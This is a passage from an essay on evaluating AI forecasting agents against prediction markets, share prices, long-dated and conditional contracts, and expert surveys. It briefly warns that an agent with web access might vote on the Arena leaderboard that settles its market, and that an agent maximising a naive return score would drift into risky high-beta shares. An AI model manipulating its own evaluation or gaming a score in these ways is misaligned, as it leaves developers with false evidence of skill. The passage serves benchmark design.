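Markets on AI progress are few and narrow. Asterisk counts dozens of them, with $25 million of trading, mostly on which company will have the best model on a given date. Kalshi's weekly version uses Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. A short wait for results is an advantage when scoring an agent, although a week is too short for the answer to help anyone make a decision, according to the article. The voting is a bigger concern, because an agent with web access might be able to vote. Employees of AI companies may also trade on release dates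 that the public doesn't know. And since the same few companies compete every week, a year of these markets provides far fewer than 52 independent tests.

### Shares and other financial assets

Financial markets have deep trading and an enormous number of prices, but a share price is not a probability. A share at $80 is not twice as likely to do anything as one at $40. The nearest equivalent of the gain over the market is the abnormal return, which is the part of a share's return that a model of risk does not explain. In the simplest version:

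abnormal return = share's return − β × market's return

Here β measures how strongly the share tends to move with the whole market. If β is 1.5 and the market rises by 10%, the share should rise by 15%, so a 15% gain shows no skill. A developer who subtracted only the market's return, without adjusting for β, would wrongly credit the agent with the other five percentage points. An agent that keeps whatever raises this score would learn to buy risky, high-β shares, and its score would stay high only until the market fell.

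A more elaborate risk model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A positive abnormal return may mean that the agent forecasts well or that the risk model omits a risk investors are paid to bear. A disappointing return is ambiguous in the same way. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem. Football has no real equivalent, because the match result shows whether the forecast was good.

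Koijen and Levy's test limits the effect of errors in β by measuring share price reactions to earnings announcements over a short period, typically one day. Over that period, company news usually matters more than a small error in β. The score is the fraction of the variation in abnormal returns that the model's predictions and the earnings surprise together explain. Detecting a one-percentage-point improvement in this score takes roughly 600 announcements if they are independent. Companies make more than 2,000 a quarter, so a developer could detect such an improvement within one earnings season.

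Koijen and Levy also tried two ways of improving the models automatically. One rewrote the models' instructions by trial and error. It cut the squared error in training by about 30%, but mainly by correcting a general tendency to expect too much from good results. One instruction it produced was to assume that "good" is already "priced in". Like correcting the favourite-longshot bias, this made the forecasts fit better without separating winners from losers much more accurately. The other method built up a rulebook from past mistakes and raised the explained share to about 17%, and to 19% for Claude Opus 4.5.

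The score measures how well a model predicts other traders' reactions. If investors overreact to an announcement, a model that correctly estimates the company's value will score lower than one that predicts the overreaction. Closing line value has the same limitation.

Backtests are especially risky in finance. Koijen and Levy point out that even a language model trained only on text from before 2015 relies on a design first published in 2017. It may find patterns in old prices that investors at the time lacked the tools to find, and that disappeared once investors had those tools. Their benchmark therefore runs live, and had more than 40 active entries soon after its launch in July 2026.

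### Contracts that take years to settle

Many important questions won't be settled for years, and market prices on them can be wrong even when traders know the right probability. Buying a contract ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. If safe investments pay 4% a year, $1 in four years is worth about 85 cents today. Someone who knows that an event has a 1% chance will pay at most 84.6 cents for a "no" contract, even though it is 99% certain to pay $1, so they have no reason to bet against the event unless "yes" costs more than 15.4 cents.

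The table shows the range of prices at which a trader would neither buy nor sell, if the trader knows the true chance and plans to hold the contract for all four years.

| True chance | Lowest price of "yes" | Highest price of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 cents | 15.4 cents |
| 10% | 8.5 cents | 23.1 cents |
| 50% | 42.7 cents | 57.3 cents |
| 90% | 76.9 cents | 91.5 cents |
| 99% | 84.6 cents | 99.1 cents |

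A longshot's price can be too high by much more than it can be too low, and the reverse is true for favourites. Bürgi and colleagues report that Page and Clemen found longshots overpriced and favourites underpriced on Intrade, a former prediction market, in contracts far from closing. The errors were no longer significant near closing.

A reader's comment under Gelman's post gives another example, a Polymarket contract priced at 3 cents on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. With a year to run and 4% interest, the price of an impossible event can reach 3.8 cents before buying "no" and holding it to the end earns more than interest would. An agent that knew about interest rates and so forecast zero would be more accurate than this price and hundreds like it.

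A platform can shrink the range by paying interest on the money it holds. Otherwise, a developer can use only contracts with less than three months to run, for which the range is about one percentage point wide at the same interest rate. That excludes most of the long-term questions people want a yardstick for.

### Questions that begin with "if"

A conditional contract is a bet on what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether there will be a recession if the central bank makes an emergency rate cut. If the bank doesn't cut, everyone gets their money back. The price can be an excellent forecast of whether a recession will follow a cut and still be misleading about the cut's effect.

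Suppose the economy has a 30% chance of being weak. The bank makes an emergency cut 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 10% of the time if it is strong. The cut reduces the chance of a recession from 60% to 50% in a weak economy, and from 10% to 5% in a strong one. Even though the cut helps in both cases, the correct prices are 40 cents for a recession with a cut and 14 cents for a recession without one. The price with a cut is higher because most cuts happen when the economy is already weak.

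These prices are a fair yardstick for a model that forecasts what will happen when the bank cuts, but not for one that estimates the effect of cutting, because that estimate could be right and still differ from the prices. The two models should agree only if the decision is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome, for example because it was made by lottery. Conditional contracts also shrink the sample. In this example the bank cuts 31% of the time, so 69% of the contracts that depend on a cut never produce a result to score.

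Few such prices exist. According to Asterisk, the forecasting site Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but the people who might use the answers have not done so.

### Research with no market at all

No one trades contracts on most research questions, such as whether a new alloy will resist corrosion or which of 50 compounds will bind to a protein. The developer can still keep the other parts of the method: sealed forecasts, results from outside the agent's reach, and a reference forecast that the agent did not produce. A survey of experts or a simple statistical model can provide the reference. *Prediction Without Markets*, by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, notes that advocates of prediction markets have paid little attention to how much better the markets are than such alternatives. For core inflation and unemployment, economists' forecasts in Bloomberg's survey were about as accurate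 as Kalshi's prices.

A survey of experts is a weaker check than a good market price, because the experts usually lose nothing by being wrong and nobody profits by correcting them. Comfortably beating a survey is therefore weaker evidence of a leak than comfortably beating such a price.

The other option is to test the agent on subjects that have prices and hope that its skill carries over. Its working habits might, such as checking for data leaks, keeping models simple and stopping when it has found nothing. The finished model won't, since a program that forecasts football from team ratings can't forecast corrosion.

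Evidence from people is mildly encouraging. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that prediction markets and forecasting polls were equally good at identifying the best forecasters, and that relying on a small elite helped in both. But the study compared two ways of collecting people's forecasts, and doesn't show that someone who is good at forecasting elections can forecast chemistry. Evidence from AI is less encouraging, because Koijen and Levy found that different language models did best in different industries, even though the task was the same.

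A developer can test whether skill carries over between subjects by having several agents build models for football, inflation and temperature, and checking whether the agents that do best on two subjects also do best on the third. Five agents would be too few, because the leader on the first two subjects would have a one-in-five chance of leading on the third by luck. Even a clear success might not extend to research, because subjects with market prices tend to have long records of similar events, while a research question may have almost no past data. An agent that is excellent at learning from 30 seasons of football might do badly with 12 measurements.
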